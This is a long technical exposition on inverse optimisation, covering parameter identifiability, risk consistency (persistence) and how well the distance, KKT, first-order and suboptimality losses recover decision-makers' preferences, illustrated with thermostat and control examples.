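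Aswani and colleagues simulated this problem with θ₀ = 1 and noise of variance 1, estimating θ by trying every value on a fine grid. Over 100 repetitions, the average error in θ fell from 0.26 with 10 observations to 0.0009 with 1,000. They also simulated a strongly convex problem, minimising x² − (θ + u)x over x from 0 to 1, with θ₀ = 0.5 and u spread evenly between 0 and 2. There the average error fell from 0.46 to 0.006. In these two experiments, the estimates were more accurate without strong convexity. In the linear problem, an error of 0.1 in θ puts the prediction at the wrong end of the interval for 5% of inputs, which raises the risk by 0.2. In the strongly convex problem, the same error moves predictions by at most 0.05 and raises the risk by about 0.002.

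The parameter is much harder to identify when a linear problem never changes. As Ahmadi and colleagues point out, consistency requires that the data determine the parameter, but a single observed vertex is compatible with a cone of cost vectors. The requirement that solutions be unique also fails unless the analyst excludes costs perpendicular to a flat side of the feasible region.

Cost vectors perpendicular to a flat side of the feasible region tend to fit noisy data best. *An Ensemble Learning Framework for Model Fitting and Evaluation* proves that at least one best-fitting cost vector is always of this kind when fit is measured by the total distance between recorded and optimal decisions. For the bakery with two flour mills, the only such directions are (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). If its true costs are (1, 2), an analyst who always picks from this list will never get close to them.

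A fixed linear problem can satisfy the condition if Θ is small enough. If the analyst already knew that the bakery's costs were either (1, 2) or (2, 1), the predicted orders would be (6, 4) and (4, 6) respectively, and records of its orders would show which costs were correct. But this relies on prior knowledge to exclude nearly all the costs that the data cannot.

The same paper explains why the correct-model requirement may fail in its own application, radiation treatment planning for head-and-neck cancer. In place of observed decisions, it uses eight predictions of the best dose for each patient, from four machine-learning models and a rescaled version of each. The models have their own biases, and some are known to predict doses that favour sparing healthy organs over treating the tumour. The predictions are therefore not one optimal plan plus independent noise.

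Using fewer predictions helped here, although using more should help when errors average zero. The best version with all eight predictions produced plans that met every clinical criterion met by the patient's actual plan in 60.9% of cases, compared with 83.9% for a selection of four. The paper suggests that the large variation in the quality of the predictions caused this.

### Linear-quadratic control

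Some problems have enough structure to identify a whole matrix of preferences. Zhang and Ringh (2023), in *Inverse linear-quadratic discrete-time finite-horizon optimal control for indistinguishable homogeneous agents*, consider many identical agents that move over N time steps, such as the birds in a flock. Each agent has a state zₜ, a list of n numbers such as its position and speed, which changes according to

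zₜ₊₁ = Azₜ + Bvₜ.

The matrices A and B are known, and vₜ is the control that the agent chooses at time t. The agent minimises the sum of zₜ′Czₜ over all N steps plus the sum of ‖vₜ‖² over the first N − 1. The analyst wants to recover the matrix C, which describes how much the agent dislikes being away from zero in each direction.

The ‖vₜ‖² terms make the total cost strongly convex in the controls for every admissible C. To identify C, Zhang and Ringh also need A to be invertible, the columns of B to be linearly independent, and the controls to be able to steer the state anywhere, given enough steps. The number of time steps N must be at least n + 1.

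The case of one state variable and two time steps shows what these assumptions do. Let A and B both equal 1, so that z₂ = z₁ + v₁, and write c for the single entry of C. The best control leads to

z₂ = z₁/(1 + c).

An agent that moves from 10 to 5 has c = 1, and one that moves from 10 to 2 has c = 4. If A were zero, the agent would end at zero whatever c was, and if B were zero, its control would have no effect. Recovering c also depends on fixing the control's weight at 1. If the weight were an unknown r, the formula would contain c/r in place of c, and the analyst could recover only that ratio.

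With more state variables, a single move is not enough. With two state variables and one control, C has three unknown entries, but the rule linking the state to the control at each step has only two coefficients, so the analyst needs at least two moves, and therefore three time steps.

The starting states also have to vary. In the one-variable case, an agent that starts at 0 stays there for every c. In general, the data must include n linearly independent starting states. These act as the inputs and provide the variation that changes in the weather provide for the thermostat.

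Zhang and Ringh's agents are also indistinguishable, so the analyst sees all their positions at each time step but not which agent moved where. Suppose three agents start at 10, 6 and 2 and are next seen at 1, 5 and 3. The sum of their squared positions falls from 140 to 35, a quarter of its initial value, so the analyst can infer without matching agents between snapshots that each one halved its distance from zero, and that c = 1. Zhang and Ringh's method likewise uses only sums of products of the states, which don't depend on the order in which the agents are listed. It recovers C exactly from noiseless data by solving a convex problem whose size does not depend on the number of agents.

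Noise adds to squared positions, so the analyst has to know its covariance to subtract it. If each position in the example had noise of variance 1, the expected sums would be 143 and 38, and an analyst who ignored the noise would calculate c as about 0.94. Observing more agents would not remove this bias. Zhang and Ringh prove that their estimate converges in probability to the true C as the number of agents grows, provided that the noise is independent, averages zero and has a known covariance, that the starting states vary in every direction, and that a bound on the size of C is known.

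### A local test

Comparing θ₀ with every other parameter value is often difficult, but comparing it with nearby values may require only derivatives. *Inverse Optimal Control with Convex Features and Box Constraints* tests whether every small change in θ has a first-order effect on the decisions. Let J be the matrix in which each row holds the derivatives of one observed decision with respect to the parameters. The test succeeds if the Gram matrix J′J is positive definite at θ₀.

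For the thermostat at θ = (1, 2), the row for 70 degrees outside is (1, 0.5) and the row for 72 is (0.5, 0.5). The test fails with the first row alone, because the determinant of the Gram matrix is 0, but succeeds with both rows, which give a determinant of 0.0625. Days at 70 and 70.2 degrees also pass the test, but the determinant is a hundred times smaller.

A parameter can pass the test even if a value further away predicts the same decision. For example, if the best decision is θ², a true θ of 3 passes, but −3 also predicts a decision of 9. A parameter can also fail the test when no other value fits the data. If the best decision is θ³, the derivative at θ = 0 is zero, but no other θ predicts a decision of 0.

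The derivatives must also exist, and they may not where a constraint is just becoming active. If the choice is the smaller of θ and 1, it rises one for one with θ until θ reaches 1, then stays constant, so it has no derivative at θ = 1. The test must also use only what the analyst observes. An analyst who records an agent's positions but not its controls needs every small change in θ to affect the positions.

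When the test succeeds, the paper also bounds the effect of noise. If the total error in the observations is δ, a best-fitting parameter close enough to the true one differs from it by at most a constant times δ. This bound does not by itself imply that errors average out over many records, as they do under estimation consistency.

*Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (2025) proposes a local test based directly on the optimality conditions. The test projects the gradient of the objective to eliminate the unknown multipliers, then checks whether the remaining equations determine θ. When those equations are linear in θ, they determine it if their coefficient matrix has linearly independent columns.

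This explains why the two people who share a pair of dimmer switches revealed their weights by choosing (1, 0.4), even though the first lamp was at its limit. The first lamp's equation contains an unknown multiplier, so it is dropped. The second lamp's equation is 0.4θ₁ = 0.4θ₂, so the weights are equal. When both lamps are at their limits, no equation is left to determine the weights.

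## Risk consistency, or persistence, as the standard for an estimator

When it is always 70 degrees outside, no estimator can recover the thermostat parameters, because a whole line of them predicts the same setpoint. An estimator can still predict that setpoint, and do so more accurately as records accumulate. Aswani and colleagues make this aim exact in their definition of risk consistency. An estimate θ̂ₙ based on n records is risk consistent if

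Q(θ̂ₙ) → min over θ in Θ of Q(θ), in probability.

An estimator is risk consistent if the probability that its risk exceeds the lowest attainable risk by more than any fixed amount tends to zero as the sample grows. This requires only that a lowest risk exists, so risk consistency can apply even when there isn't exactly one true parameter and estimation consistency is therefore undefined.

Suppose the occupant's setpoint is 74 when it is 70 degrees outside, and the noise in the records has a variance of 1. Minimising the sample risk Qₙ then means choosing a parameter that predicts the average record. If 100 records average 74.1, the best-fitting parameters form the line θ₂ = 4.1 − 1.9θ₁. Each has a risk of 1 + 0.1² = 1.01, and the lowest attainable risk is 1. The average of 100 records has a variance of 0.01, so the expected excess risk is about 0.01, and after 10,000 records it is about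 0.0001. But θ₁ can still be anything from 0 to the largest value that Θ allows.

### Which kind of consistency implies the other

Estimation consistency generally implies risk consistency, as Aswani and colleagues note, but only if the risk is sufficiently continuous. Otherwise a parameter very close to θ₀ may predict much worse than θ₀ does.

For example, suppose a person chooses x between −1 and 1 to minimise θx, and there is no input. If θ₀ = 0, the person is indifferent, and we assume that their choices are spread evenly over the interval and recorded without noise. The risk at θ = 0 is zero, because every choice is optimal. Any positive θ predicts −1 and has a risk of 4/3. The estimates 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on therefore converge to θ₀, but their risk stays at 4/3. Aswani (2017), in *Statistics with Set-Valued Functions Applications to Inverse Approximate Optimization*, uses the same jump,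 with the signs reversed, to show that parameters can converge when the predicted decisions do not.

The three-part identifiability condition excludes this case because it requires ties to have probability zero. For almost every input, a small enough change in θ then has little effect on the prediction. This makes Q continuous even if the forward problem is linear. Under that condition, estimation consistency does imply risk consistency.

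Risk consistency does not always imply estimation consistency, as the thermostat at 70 degrees shows. The implication does hold when a single parameter attains the lowest risk, Q is continuous, and Θ is closed and bounded. As in the proof of estimation consistency, the risk away from that parameter then stays above the minimum by some fixed amount. Under these assumptions, the two standards are equivalent when the model is correct and has one best parameter, but they differ when several parameters tie.

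### Where the word "persistence" comes from

The term comes from work on a different problem in statistics. In *Persistence in high-dimensional linear predictor selection and the virtue of overparametrization*, Greenshtein and Ritov (2004) studied how to predict an outcome Y by a linear combination β₁X₁ + … + βₘXₘ of explanatory variables when there are many more variables than observations. They let the number of variables m grow as n^α, where n is the number of observations and α > 1. If α = 1.5, for instance, there are 1,000 variables for 100 observations and a million for 10,000.

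With so many variables, the analyst has to restrict the choice to some set Bₙ of coefficient vectors. Greenshtein and Ritov consider vectors with at most k(n) non-zero entries, and vectors whose absolute entries sum to at most b(n). Let L(β) be the expected squared prediction error, and let βₙ* be the vector in Bₙ with the lowest L. A procedure that selects β̂ₙ is persistent if

L(β̂ₙ) − L(βₙ*) → 0, in probability,

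for every sequence of data distributions, one for each n, from the classes under study. The distribution, the set of predictors and the best predictor may all change with n.

This definition does not require a true model. Greenshtein and Ritov say they are not trying to estimate "a metaphysical unknown parameter, which may or may not exist". They also point out that collinearity, where some explanatory variables are nearly combinations of others, is not a problem under their criterion. If an analyst includes a person's height in both centimetres and inches, the data cannot determine the two coefficients separately, but this does not harm the predictions. Similarly, the data could not separate the occupant's taste from the thermostat's sensor error, but this did not harm predictions of the setpoint, which depended only on their sum.

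Persistence is still demanding in this setting. Greenshtein and Ritov prove that the lasso, which is least squares with a limit b(n) on the sum of absolute coefficients, is persistent if b(n) grows more slowly than (n/log n)^(1/4). The loss L is a quadratic function of β, and its coefficients are expected products of pairs of variables. With probability tending to one, every sample average of such a product is within a constant times √(log n / n) of its expectation. The sample loss and the true loss therefore differ by at most (1 + b(n))² times that amount, which tends to zero under this condition on b(n). For the other kind of set, they show that no procedure is persistent in general once k(n) grows as fast as n/log n.

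*Best subset selection, persistence in high-dimensional statistical learning and optimization* (Greenshtein, 2006) extends the definition to other predictors and loss functions. One motivating example is a program for reading handwritten zip codes, trained on 7,291 examples. Each image had 256 pixels, but combinations of up to seven pixels gave about 10¹⁶ explanatory variables. There were too few examples to find the best of all possible predictors. Greenshtein instead asks for a predictor nearly as good as the best in a set that the sample size can support, and calls this standard "reasonably high, yet realistic".

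*High-dimensional variable selection* (2007) uses "persistent" and "predictive risk consistent" as synonyms, and Dong and Zeng also treat persistence and risk consistency as the same thing. Inverse optimisation uses a simpler form of the idea. The forward problem and Θ stay fixed as data accumulate, so the lowest attainable risk is a fixed number, and convergence need only hold for the one distribution that generates the data. The difficulty is that the solution of an optimisation problem may jump as its parameters vary, whereas a linear predictor changes smoothly with its coefficients.

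Greenshtein and Ritov add that persistence is most appealing when perfect prediction is impossible. If the best loss were 1/n, a predictor with a loss of 10/n would count as persistent, even though its loss would be ten times the best. This concern does not arise for noisy decisions from a strictly convex problem, because the lowest risk in a correct model is the variance of the noise.

### Why minimising the sample risk is enough

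Aswani and colleagues prove that, for a strictly convex objective, any parameter that minimises Qₙ, or is close enough to a minimiser, is risk consistent. They make the same assumptions as in their theorem on estimation consistency, except that the parameter need not be identifiable. The records need only have finite variance.

The proof first establishes continuity in θ. If a sequence of parameters converges to θ, the corresponding optimal decisions for a fixed input u stay within a bounded region, so they have at least one cluster point. Because f and the feasible set change continuously, every cluster point is optimal for θ. Strict convexity allows only one optimal decision, so the sequence of decisions converges to it. The prediction S(u, θ) is therefore continuous in θ, and so are the squared error on each record, the sample risk Qₙ and the risk Q.

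Next, the sample risk has to be close to the true risk for every parameter at once. The ordinary law of large numbers ensures that Qₙ(θ) approaches Q(θ) for a θ fixed in advance. But the analyst chooses θ̂ₙ after seeing the data, and might pick a parameter whose sample risk is misleadingly low. Robert Jennrich's 1969 uniform law of large numbers rules this out in the limit, because under the right conditions the largest gap between Qₙ and Q over Θ tends to zero.

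Continuity is one of those conditions. Since Θ is closed and bounded, finitely many small balls cover it. The average error varies little within each ball, so it is nearly enough to apply the ordinary law to one parameter per ball. Jennrich's law also requires the squared errors to stay below some quantity with a finite average. Here (‖y‖ + B)² serves as that bound if every feasible decision lies within distance B of the origin, as Aswani and colleagues assume.

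What remains is arithmetic. Let θ* be any parameter with the lowest risk, and write the excess risk of the estimate as

Q(θ̂ₙ) − Q(θ*) = [Q(θ̂ₙ) − Qₙ(θ̂ₙ)] + [Qₙ(θ̂ₙ) − Qₙ(θ*)] + [Qₙ(θ*) − Q(θ*)].

The middle bracket is zero or negative, because θ̂ₙ minimises Qₙ. Each of the others is at most the largest gap between the sample risk and the true risk. Hence

0 ≤ Q(θ̂ₙ) − Q(θ*) ≤ 2 · max over θ in Θ of |Qₙ(θ) − Q(θ)|,

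and the right-hand side tends to zero. If θ̂ₙ only nearly minimises Qₙ, the middle bracket may be slightly positive, but it too tends to zero.

It makes no difference to this argument how many parameters attain the lowest risk, since θ* can be any of them.

The bound is good enough to prove convergence but can be very loose. For example, the 100 thermostat records from earlier average 74.1. If their squared deviations from 74 average exactly 1, the sample risk of a parameter that predicts a setpoint s exceeds its true risk by 0.2(74 − s). This gap is largest, at 0.8, for parameters that predict 70. The bound therefore allows an excess risk of up to 1.6, but the actual excess is 0.01.

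### When the objective is not strictly convex

Without strict convexity, the best decision may jump as θ changes, and the first step of the proof fails. An estimate can then be as close as we like to the best-fitting parameter and still predict badly. For the indifferent person who minimises θx, only θ = 0 fits every choice perfectly, so an exact search would find it. But a computer with finite precision might return 0.001, which has a risk of 4/3.

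Aswani and colleagues recover a weaker result by letting the model predict near-optimal decisions. They choose a tolerance ε > 0 and accept every decision that has an objective value at most ε above the minimum and violates each constraint by at most ε. The regularised risk Q(θ; ε) is the expected squared distance from a record to the nearest such decision.

With ε = 0.1, a person with θ = 1 may now choose anything from −1.1 to −0.9. For θ = 0.1 the range is −1.1 to 0, and for θ = 0.05 it is −1.1 to 1. The range now grows steadily as θ approaches zero instead of jumping, so Q(θ; ε) is continuous. The rest of the proof then holds, and minimising the sample version of Q(θ; ε) attains the lowest possible value of Q(θ; ε) in the limit.

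That is less useful than it sounds, because a parameter can have a low risk just by allowing almost any choice. Suppose the true θ is 1, so the person always chooses −1, and the records are −2 or 0 with equal probability. With ε = 0.1, the true parameter has a regularised risk of 0.81. The parameter θ = 0 allows everything from −1.1 to 1.1 and has a regularised risk of only 0.405. By this measure, the best prediction is that the person is indifferent between all feasible choices, which does not help forecast the next one. Reducing ε does not solve the problem, since θ = 0 makes every feasible decision exactly optimal.

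If the parameter estimates converge to the true value, the predicted decisions can cluster only around decisions that are acceptable under that value, though they may miss many of the acceptable ones. Aswani proves this for an estimator that also measures how far people's decisions are from optimal. For example, with the estimates 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the model always predicts −1, although every choice is optimal for an indifferent person. Aswani shows that the predictions recover the whole set of acceptable decisions in the limit if the objective is strictly convex or if people accept decisions that are somewhat worse than optimal.

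### Several objectives and a finite number of weights

Dong and Zeng extend the proof to decisions that trade off several objectives. The efficient set P(θ) replaces the single best decision, and M(θ) replaces Q(θ). If the objectives are strictly convex, P(θ) changes continuously with θ, and minimising the sample version of M is risk consistent by the same bound of twice the largest gap.

An analyst can rarely compute the whole efficient set, however. Dong and Zeng's practical estimator uses the best decisions for K weight vectors, which adds an error of its own. Let A be the largest distance from any efficient decision to the nearest computed one, over all θ in Θ. If no feasible decision is further than B from the origin and no record further than R, using K weight vectors raises the sample risk by at most

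A(A + 2B + 2R).

It never lowers the risk, because the computed decisions are only a part of the efficient set.

Strong convexity keeps A under control. Dong and Zeng state that, for any two weight vectors w and w′,

‖S(w, θ) − S(w′, θ)‖ ≤ (2L/λ)‖w − w′‖,

where λ is the smallest of the objectives' strong convexity constants. They calculate L from the largest absolute value of the objectives, which cannot be right in general. Suppose two people want 72 and 72.2 degrees, have squared-distance objectives and can choose only setpoints between those two. The formula then gives a bound of about 0.06‖w − w′‖, but the setpoint actually moves by 0.14‖w − w′‖. The inequality does hold if L comes from the steepest slope of the objectives instead. Since those slopes are bounded under Dong and Zeng's assumptions, their convergence theorems are unaffected.

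For the couple who want 72 and 74 degrees, 21 evenly spaced weights give setpoints 0.1 degrees apart, so every efficient setpoint is within 0.05 degrees of a computed one. If the thermostat's limits are 72 and 74 and all records fall between 71 and 75, measuring temperatures from 73 gives B = 1 and R = 2, and sampling the weights raises the sample risk by at most 0.30. With 201 weights, the increase is at most 0.03.

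This error does not depend on the number of records N, so it adds to the usual gap between sample and true risk. Dong and Zeng conclude that the risk of their estimate converges to the lowest attainable M as N and K both grow, with no restriction on which grows faster. Strict convexity would be enough for this, because the best decision is then continuous in w and θ together, which forces A to zero on a closed and bounded set. Strong convexity also gives a rate of convergence.

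They also give a guarantee for a finite sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of the estimate, calculated with the same K weight vectors, exceeds its sample risk by at most

[2K(B² + 2BR) + (B + R)²√(ln(1/δ)/2)] / √N.

For the couple, with 50,000 records, 21 weights and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.99 square degrees. With 201 weights it is about 9.04, which is useless because no squared error can exceed 9. Adding weights worsens the guarantee even though it improves the approximation. The convergence theorem lets K grow as fast as we like, so the factor K must come from the method of proof and not from any real harm in using more weights.

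Dong and Zeng argue that persistence is the more realistic standard for their problem. They observe that Θ*, the set of all parameters with the lowest risk, often contains more than one point, even when every objective is strongly convex, unless the analyst has prior knowledge of the parameter or of people's weights. For example, two of their problems share an efficient set, so an estimator can attain the lowest risk without finding the right problem.

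This is a good reason not to require an estimator to recover the true parameter. But a low M is a weaker result than a low Q, because the analyst can identify the nearest efficient decision only after seeing the record. To forecast tomorrow's setpoint, the analyst would also need to know something about tomorrow's weights.

### The risk converges, but the estimate may not

Dong and Zeng's consistency theorems show that the risk of the estimate converges to the lowest risk. When the risk is continuous and Θ is closed and bounded, it follows that the distance from the estimate to Θ* tends to zero. But the estimate may keep moving from one part of Θ* to another, so the theorems do not establish Dong and Zeng's claim, made after the first theorem, that the estimate "converges in probability to one point in the optimal set".

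In the earlier thermostat example at 70 degrees, suppose Θ allows θ₁ to range from 0 to 10. All the parameters on the best-fitting line have the same sample risk, so software that minimises Qₙ may return any of them. If it returns the end with θ₁ = 0 after an even number of records and the end with θ₁ = 10 after an odd number, the estimates will alternate for ever between points near (0, 4) and points near (10, −16). The risk still converges as fast as it would if the software always returned the same end, because both ends predict the average record at 70 degrees.

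A tie-breaking rule would stop the alternation. If the analyst always takes the best-fitting parameter closest to (0, 0), the estimate converges to (1.6, 0.8). It converges there whichever parameter on the line is the true one, so convergence is not evidence that the estimate is correct.

An estimate can fail to converge even when the sample contains no tie. Suppose an analyst considers only two possible occupants, one who always chooses 73 and one who always chooses 75. The real occupant chooses 74, and the noise is normally distributed with a variance of 1. Both candidates have a risk of 2, but in any sample the first fits better if the records average less than 74, and the second if they average more. Each has an even chance of being selected however many records there are, so the estimate does not converge, although its risk is minimal at every sample size.

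### When no parameter is true

Neither candidate in that example matches the real occupant, and the proof of risk consistency does not require a match, because it compares the estimate with the best parameter in Θ. *High-dimensional variable selection* makes the same point about regression, where the best linear predictor is well defined even if the true relationship is not linear.

In one of Aswani and colleagues' simulations, the decisions come from minimising (3/2)x² − (1 + u)x over x from 0 to 1, but the analyst fits the model x² − (θ + u)x. The true decision is therefore (1 + u)/3 until it reaches the limit of 1, and the model predicts (θ + u)/2 up to the same limit. Below the limit, the prediction rises with u one and a half times as fast as the true decision, for every θ. When u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 5, the risk is lowest at θ = 0.4, where it exceeds the variance of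 the noise by about 0.0024. The risk of a risk-consistent estimator approaches this minimum, and since only θ = 0.4 attains it, the estimate converges to 0.4.

But the best parameter of a false model depends on which inputs occur and how often, as well as on the decision-maker. If u were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best value would be 0.5 instead of 0.4, because it would be a compromise over a different range of inputs.

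The lowest attainable risk may also be high. Suppose it is 70 degrees outside on half of all days and 80 on the rest, and the occupant chooses 74 and 76 respectively. An analyst whose model ignores the weather can do no better than predict 75 every day, which adds 1 to the risk. A risk-consistent estimator will converge to this prediction. To do better, the analyst needs a richer model. Greenshtein and Ritov's framework allows for this by letting the set of predictors grow with the sample, within limits on how fast. The theorems of Aswani and colleagues and of Dong and Zeng keep Θ fixed, so they do not determine how quickly an analyst may add parameters to a forward problem without losing the guarantee.

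## Which estimators predict as well as possible

When the objective is strictly convex, minimising the sample risk Qₙ approaches the lowest possible risk as the sample grows. Several methods instead minimise something easier to compute, and when decisions are noisy they can keep predicting badly however much data the analyst collects.

### Violations of optimality and distances between decisions

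Keshavarz and colleagues measure how far the recorded decisions are from satisfying the KKT conditions. For each record, they choose the multipliers that bring the conditions closest to holding, then add up the squares of what is left over. Call this the KKT loss. Bertsimas and colleagues use the first-order condition. For a recorded decision y, they compute

max over feasible x of ∇f(y, u, θ)·(y − x),

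which is roughly the improvement that the decision-maker passed up, and then average its square over the records. Call this the first-order loss. If the constraints are known and f is linear in θ, both methods lead to convex problems. Without noise, the true parameter has a loss of zero under either.

When decisions are recorded with noise, Aswani and colleagues prove that neither method is estimation consistent or risk consistent in general. In their counterexample, the decision-maker minimises x² − (θ + u)x over x from 0 to 10. The true value of θ is 10, but the analyst knows only that it is between 0 and 10. The input u is 0 or 20 with equal probability, so the best decision is 5 or 10. Each recorded decision is one unit too high or too low.

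When u = 20, every θ from 0 to 10 predicts a decision of 10, so these records contain no information about θ and add the same amount to the risk whatever θ is. The records at u = 0 are 4 and 6, so the risk is lowest at θ = 10, as it should be.

The first-order loss, however, varies with θ when u = 20. At a record of 9, the objective has a slope of −(2 + θ), so the decision-maker seems to have passed up an improvement of 2 + θ by stopping one unit short of the limit. This apparent mistake shrinks as θ falls. A record of 11 does not offset this effect, because it is already past the limit and counts as no violation for any θ above 2. The estimate converges to about 9.84. With the KKT loss, records of 9 and 11 both favour a smaller θ, and the estimate converges to about 6.59. That value has a risk of about 2.45, while the lowest attainable risk is 1.

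Most of the harm comes from decisions at the limit. When u = 0, the KKT loss is nearly proportional to the squared prediction error, so minimising it would give almost the right answer.

### Simulations in which the model is right

Aswani and colleagues compared the three losses on the linear and strongly convex problems described earlier, in which minimising the distance to predicted decisions recovered θ. The table gives the average error in θ over 100 repetitions.

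| Problem | Loss | 10 records | 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Distance | 0.2616 | 0.0009 |
| Linear | KKT | 0.8686 | 0.8170 |
| Linear | First-order | 0.5552 | 0.4780 |
| Strongly convex | Distance | 0.4577 | 0.0063 |
| Strongly convex | KKT | 0.5065 | 0.0238 |
| Strongly convex | First-order | 0.9488 | 0.2962 |

The other two losses do worst on the linear problem, where almost every best decision is at a limit. The cost there is (θ + u)x with u between −1 and 1, so at the true θ of 1 the best decision is always −1. The squared violation in the first-order loss averages ½(θ + u)² for inputs where a candidate θ also predicts −1, and about 5(θ + u)² where the candidate wrongly predicts 1.

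Lowering θ from 1 produces some wrong predictions, which raise the loss. But it also brings θ + u closer to zero for most inputs, which flattens the objective, so every departure from the optimum adds less to the loss. The average loss is 0.67 at the true value and reaches its minimum of 0.38 at θ = 0.52. Minimising it therefore gives an estimate that is off by 0.48, almost exactly the error in the simulation.

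These errors also make the predictions much worse. An estimate that is too low by 0.817 predicts the wrong end of the interval for 41% of inputs. This adds about 1.6 to the risk, which is more than the noise variance of 1.

### Simulations in which the model is wrong

When no parameter is true, the analyst can still compare prediction errors. In Aswani and colleagues' earlier example, the model's predictions respond too strongly to the input. As the number of records rose from 10 to 1,000, the risk minus the noise variance fell from 0.0216 to 0.0017 with the distance loss, from 0.0249 to 0.0042 with the first-order loss, and only from 0.0168 to 0.0132 with the KKT loss. The lowest attainable value is about 0.0024, so the figure of 0.0017 must contain some sampling error.

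The KKT loss gave the best predictions of the three with both 10 and 50 records. Risk consistency is a guarantee about large samples, and a biased method may well do better on small ones. The differences in this example are also tiny compared with the noise.

In the other misspecified example, the true decision is the square root of u, capped at 1, and no optimisation problem in the model produces it. The KKT method did worse with more data; its excess risk rose from 0.039 for 10 records to 0.052 for 1,000.

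### A real thermostat

The thermostat model comes from a study by Aswani and colleagues, who used 15,500 records of the outdoor temperature and the setpoint of one thermostat in Sutardja Dai Hall, a Berkeley campus building where occupants can change setpoints through a web application. In each of 100 repetitions, they randomly split the records into 1,000 for training and 14,500 for testing, and estimated θ₁ and θ₂ from some or all of the training records.

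| Loss | Test error, 10 records | Test error, 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1.3656 | 1.3090 |
| KKT | 2.2439 | 2.2200 |
| First-order | 2.2975 | 2.2138 |

The errors are in squared degrees Fahrenheit, so with 1,000 records the typical error is about 1.14 degrees for the distance loss and 1.49 degrees for the other two. The distance loss predicted better with 10 records than either of the others did with 1,000.

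This is good evidence about the choice of loss, but it comes from one thermostat. The split was random, so the test records come from the same seasons as the training records, which makes the task easier than forecasting next summer. Parameter error can't be measured because nobody knows how much these occupants cared about energy.

### The price of the distance loss

Minimising the distance loss is NP-hard, even under strong convexity. The proof uses the earlier problem in which the best decision is the product aᵢbⱼcₖ. If the recorded decisions fill a three-dimensional table of numbers, the parameters with the lowest risk are those whose products best approximate the table, and Hillar and Lim had already proved that finding them is NP-hard. If the analyst allows only a discrete set of parameters, even finding an approximate solution can be NP-hard.

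The estimate is easy to compute in some cases. For example, if the best decision is θ + u, the estimate is the average of y − u. Aswani and colleagues offer two algorithms for harder cases.

The enumeration algorithm lays a grid over Θ, computes Qₙ at every grid point and picks the point with the lowest value. Computing Qₙ for a fixed θ is a convex problem, and with a strictly convex objective it only requires solving the forward problem once per record. If the grid is fine enough, the chosen point is as close as we like to a minimiser of Qₙ, so the consistency theorems apply. But the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With 20 values for each parameter, two parameters need 400 evaluations of Qₙ, five need 3.2 million and ten need about 10 trillion. Aswani and colleagues recommend the method for at most four or five parameters.

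The semiparametric algorithm can handle many more. It first replaces each recorded decision with a weighted average of the decisions recorded at similar inputs, which removes most of the noise. It then finds the θ for which the objective values of these smoothed decisions are as close to optimal as possible. This step is a convex problem if the constraints are known and the objective is affine in θ.

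In the thermostat example, an occupant chose 73 and 75 on two days at 70 degrees, and the suboptimality loss was lowest for someone who did not care about energy. Averaging the choices before fitting gives 74 on both days. Every parameter on the line θ₂ = 4 − 2θ₁ makes that choice exactly optimal, so the loss no longer favours the false preference.

The smoothing needs a lot of data, especially when the input has many components. With a single input variable, the proven bound on the error of the smoothed decisions shrinks at the rate n^(−1/18), where n is the number of records, so halving it takes about 262,000 times as many records. The simulations converged much faster. In a ten-dimensional version of the square-root example, the excess risk with smoothing fell from 0.418 with 10 records to 0.066 with 1,000, while with the KKT loss it rose from 0.365 to 0.521. The proof that the algorithm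 is consistent assumes a correct and identifiable model, so it does not cover this example.

Aswani and colleagues' largest simulation has up to 100 parameters. The decision-maker wants more of everything, subject to a limit that varies with the input, so every best decision is at the limit. With 1,000 records and 100 parameters, the results were:

| Method | Error in θ | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
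| Semiparametric | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| First-order loss | 8.2 | 48.3 |
| KKT loss | 17.8 | 302.1 |

The noise variance, summed over the 100 decision variables, is 100. The KKT method's prediction error is therefore about four times a perfect model's, while the semiparametric method's is only about 6% higher than a perfect model's.

### The suboptimality loss and its guarantee

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues accept that the distance loss is the right target for prediction, and look for something that a computer can minimise in its place. Their suboptimality loss leads to a convex problem when the candidate objectives are linear in θ. It also limits the prediction error. If every candidate objective is strongly convex with constant γ, then for any feasible decision

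first-order loss ≥ suboptimality loss ≥ (γ/2) × squared prediction error,

where the first-order loss is not squared. The second inequality is the price on mistakes from the start of the report: a decision far from the predicted one must cost noticeably more.

To guard against overfitting, the estimator minimises the worst-case loss over all distributions of inputs and decisions within a certain distance of the recorded one, rather than the average loss over the records. The distance depends on how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other (the Wasserstein distance). If it is set large enough to include the true distribution with 95% probability, the worst-case loss J is an upper bound on the expected suboptimality of future decisions with at least that probability. When this bound holds, the expected squared prediction error is at most 2J/γ. In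 the thermostat model, γ is at least 2, so if J were 3, the mean squared error would be at most 3.

Unlike the consistency theorems, this guarantee holds for a finite sample. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues report that, in their numerical tests, the method often predicted new decisions better than minimising either the distance loss or the first-order loss.

But an upper bound on the error does not guarantee the lowest attainable error, and the paper points out that measurement noise destroys consistency. Suppose that the outside temperature is 70 degrees on half of all days and 72 on the rest, the true parameter is (1, 2), and each recorded setpoint is one degree too high or too low. The true parameter has a risk of 1 and an average suboptimality loss of 2. The parameter (0, 3.5) has a higher risk, 1.25, but a lower average suboptimality loss, also 1.25, because its objective is flatter.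 An analyst who minimises the average suboptimality loss will therefore choose (0, 3.5), which predicts worse and implies that the occupant does not care about energy.

### Learning from one decision at a time

An online shop may want to update its estimate after every purchase without going back over the whole record. Dong and colleagues do this with the distance loss. After seeing the input uₜ and decision yₜ, they choose the next estimate as

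θₜ₊₁ = the θ in Θ that minimises ½‖θ − θₜ‖² + ηₜ ‖yₜ − S(uₜ, θ)‖².

The first term keeps the new estimate near the old one, and the second moves it towards explaining the latest decision. The learning rate ηₜ shrinks like 1/√t, so later decisions have less effect. If the current estimate already predicts the decision exactly, it does not change.

They measure performance by regret, which is the total loss of the successive estimates minus the total loss of the best fixed parameter chosen with hindsight. After T decisions, the regret is at most

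4√2 (B + R)Dκ√T / λ,

where B, R and D limit the size of the feasible decisions, the records and the parameters, λ is the strong convexity constant, and κ limits how much θ can alter the slopes of the objective. The average regret per decision therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, and the average loss converges to the lowest attainable risk.

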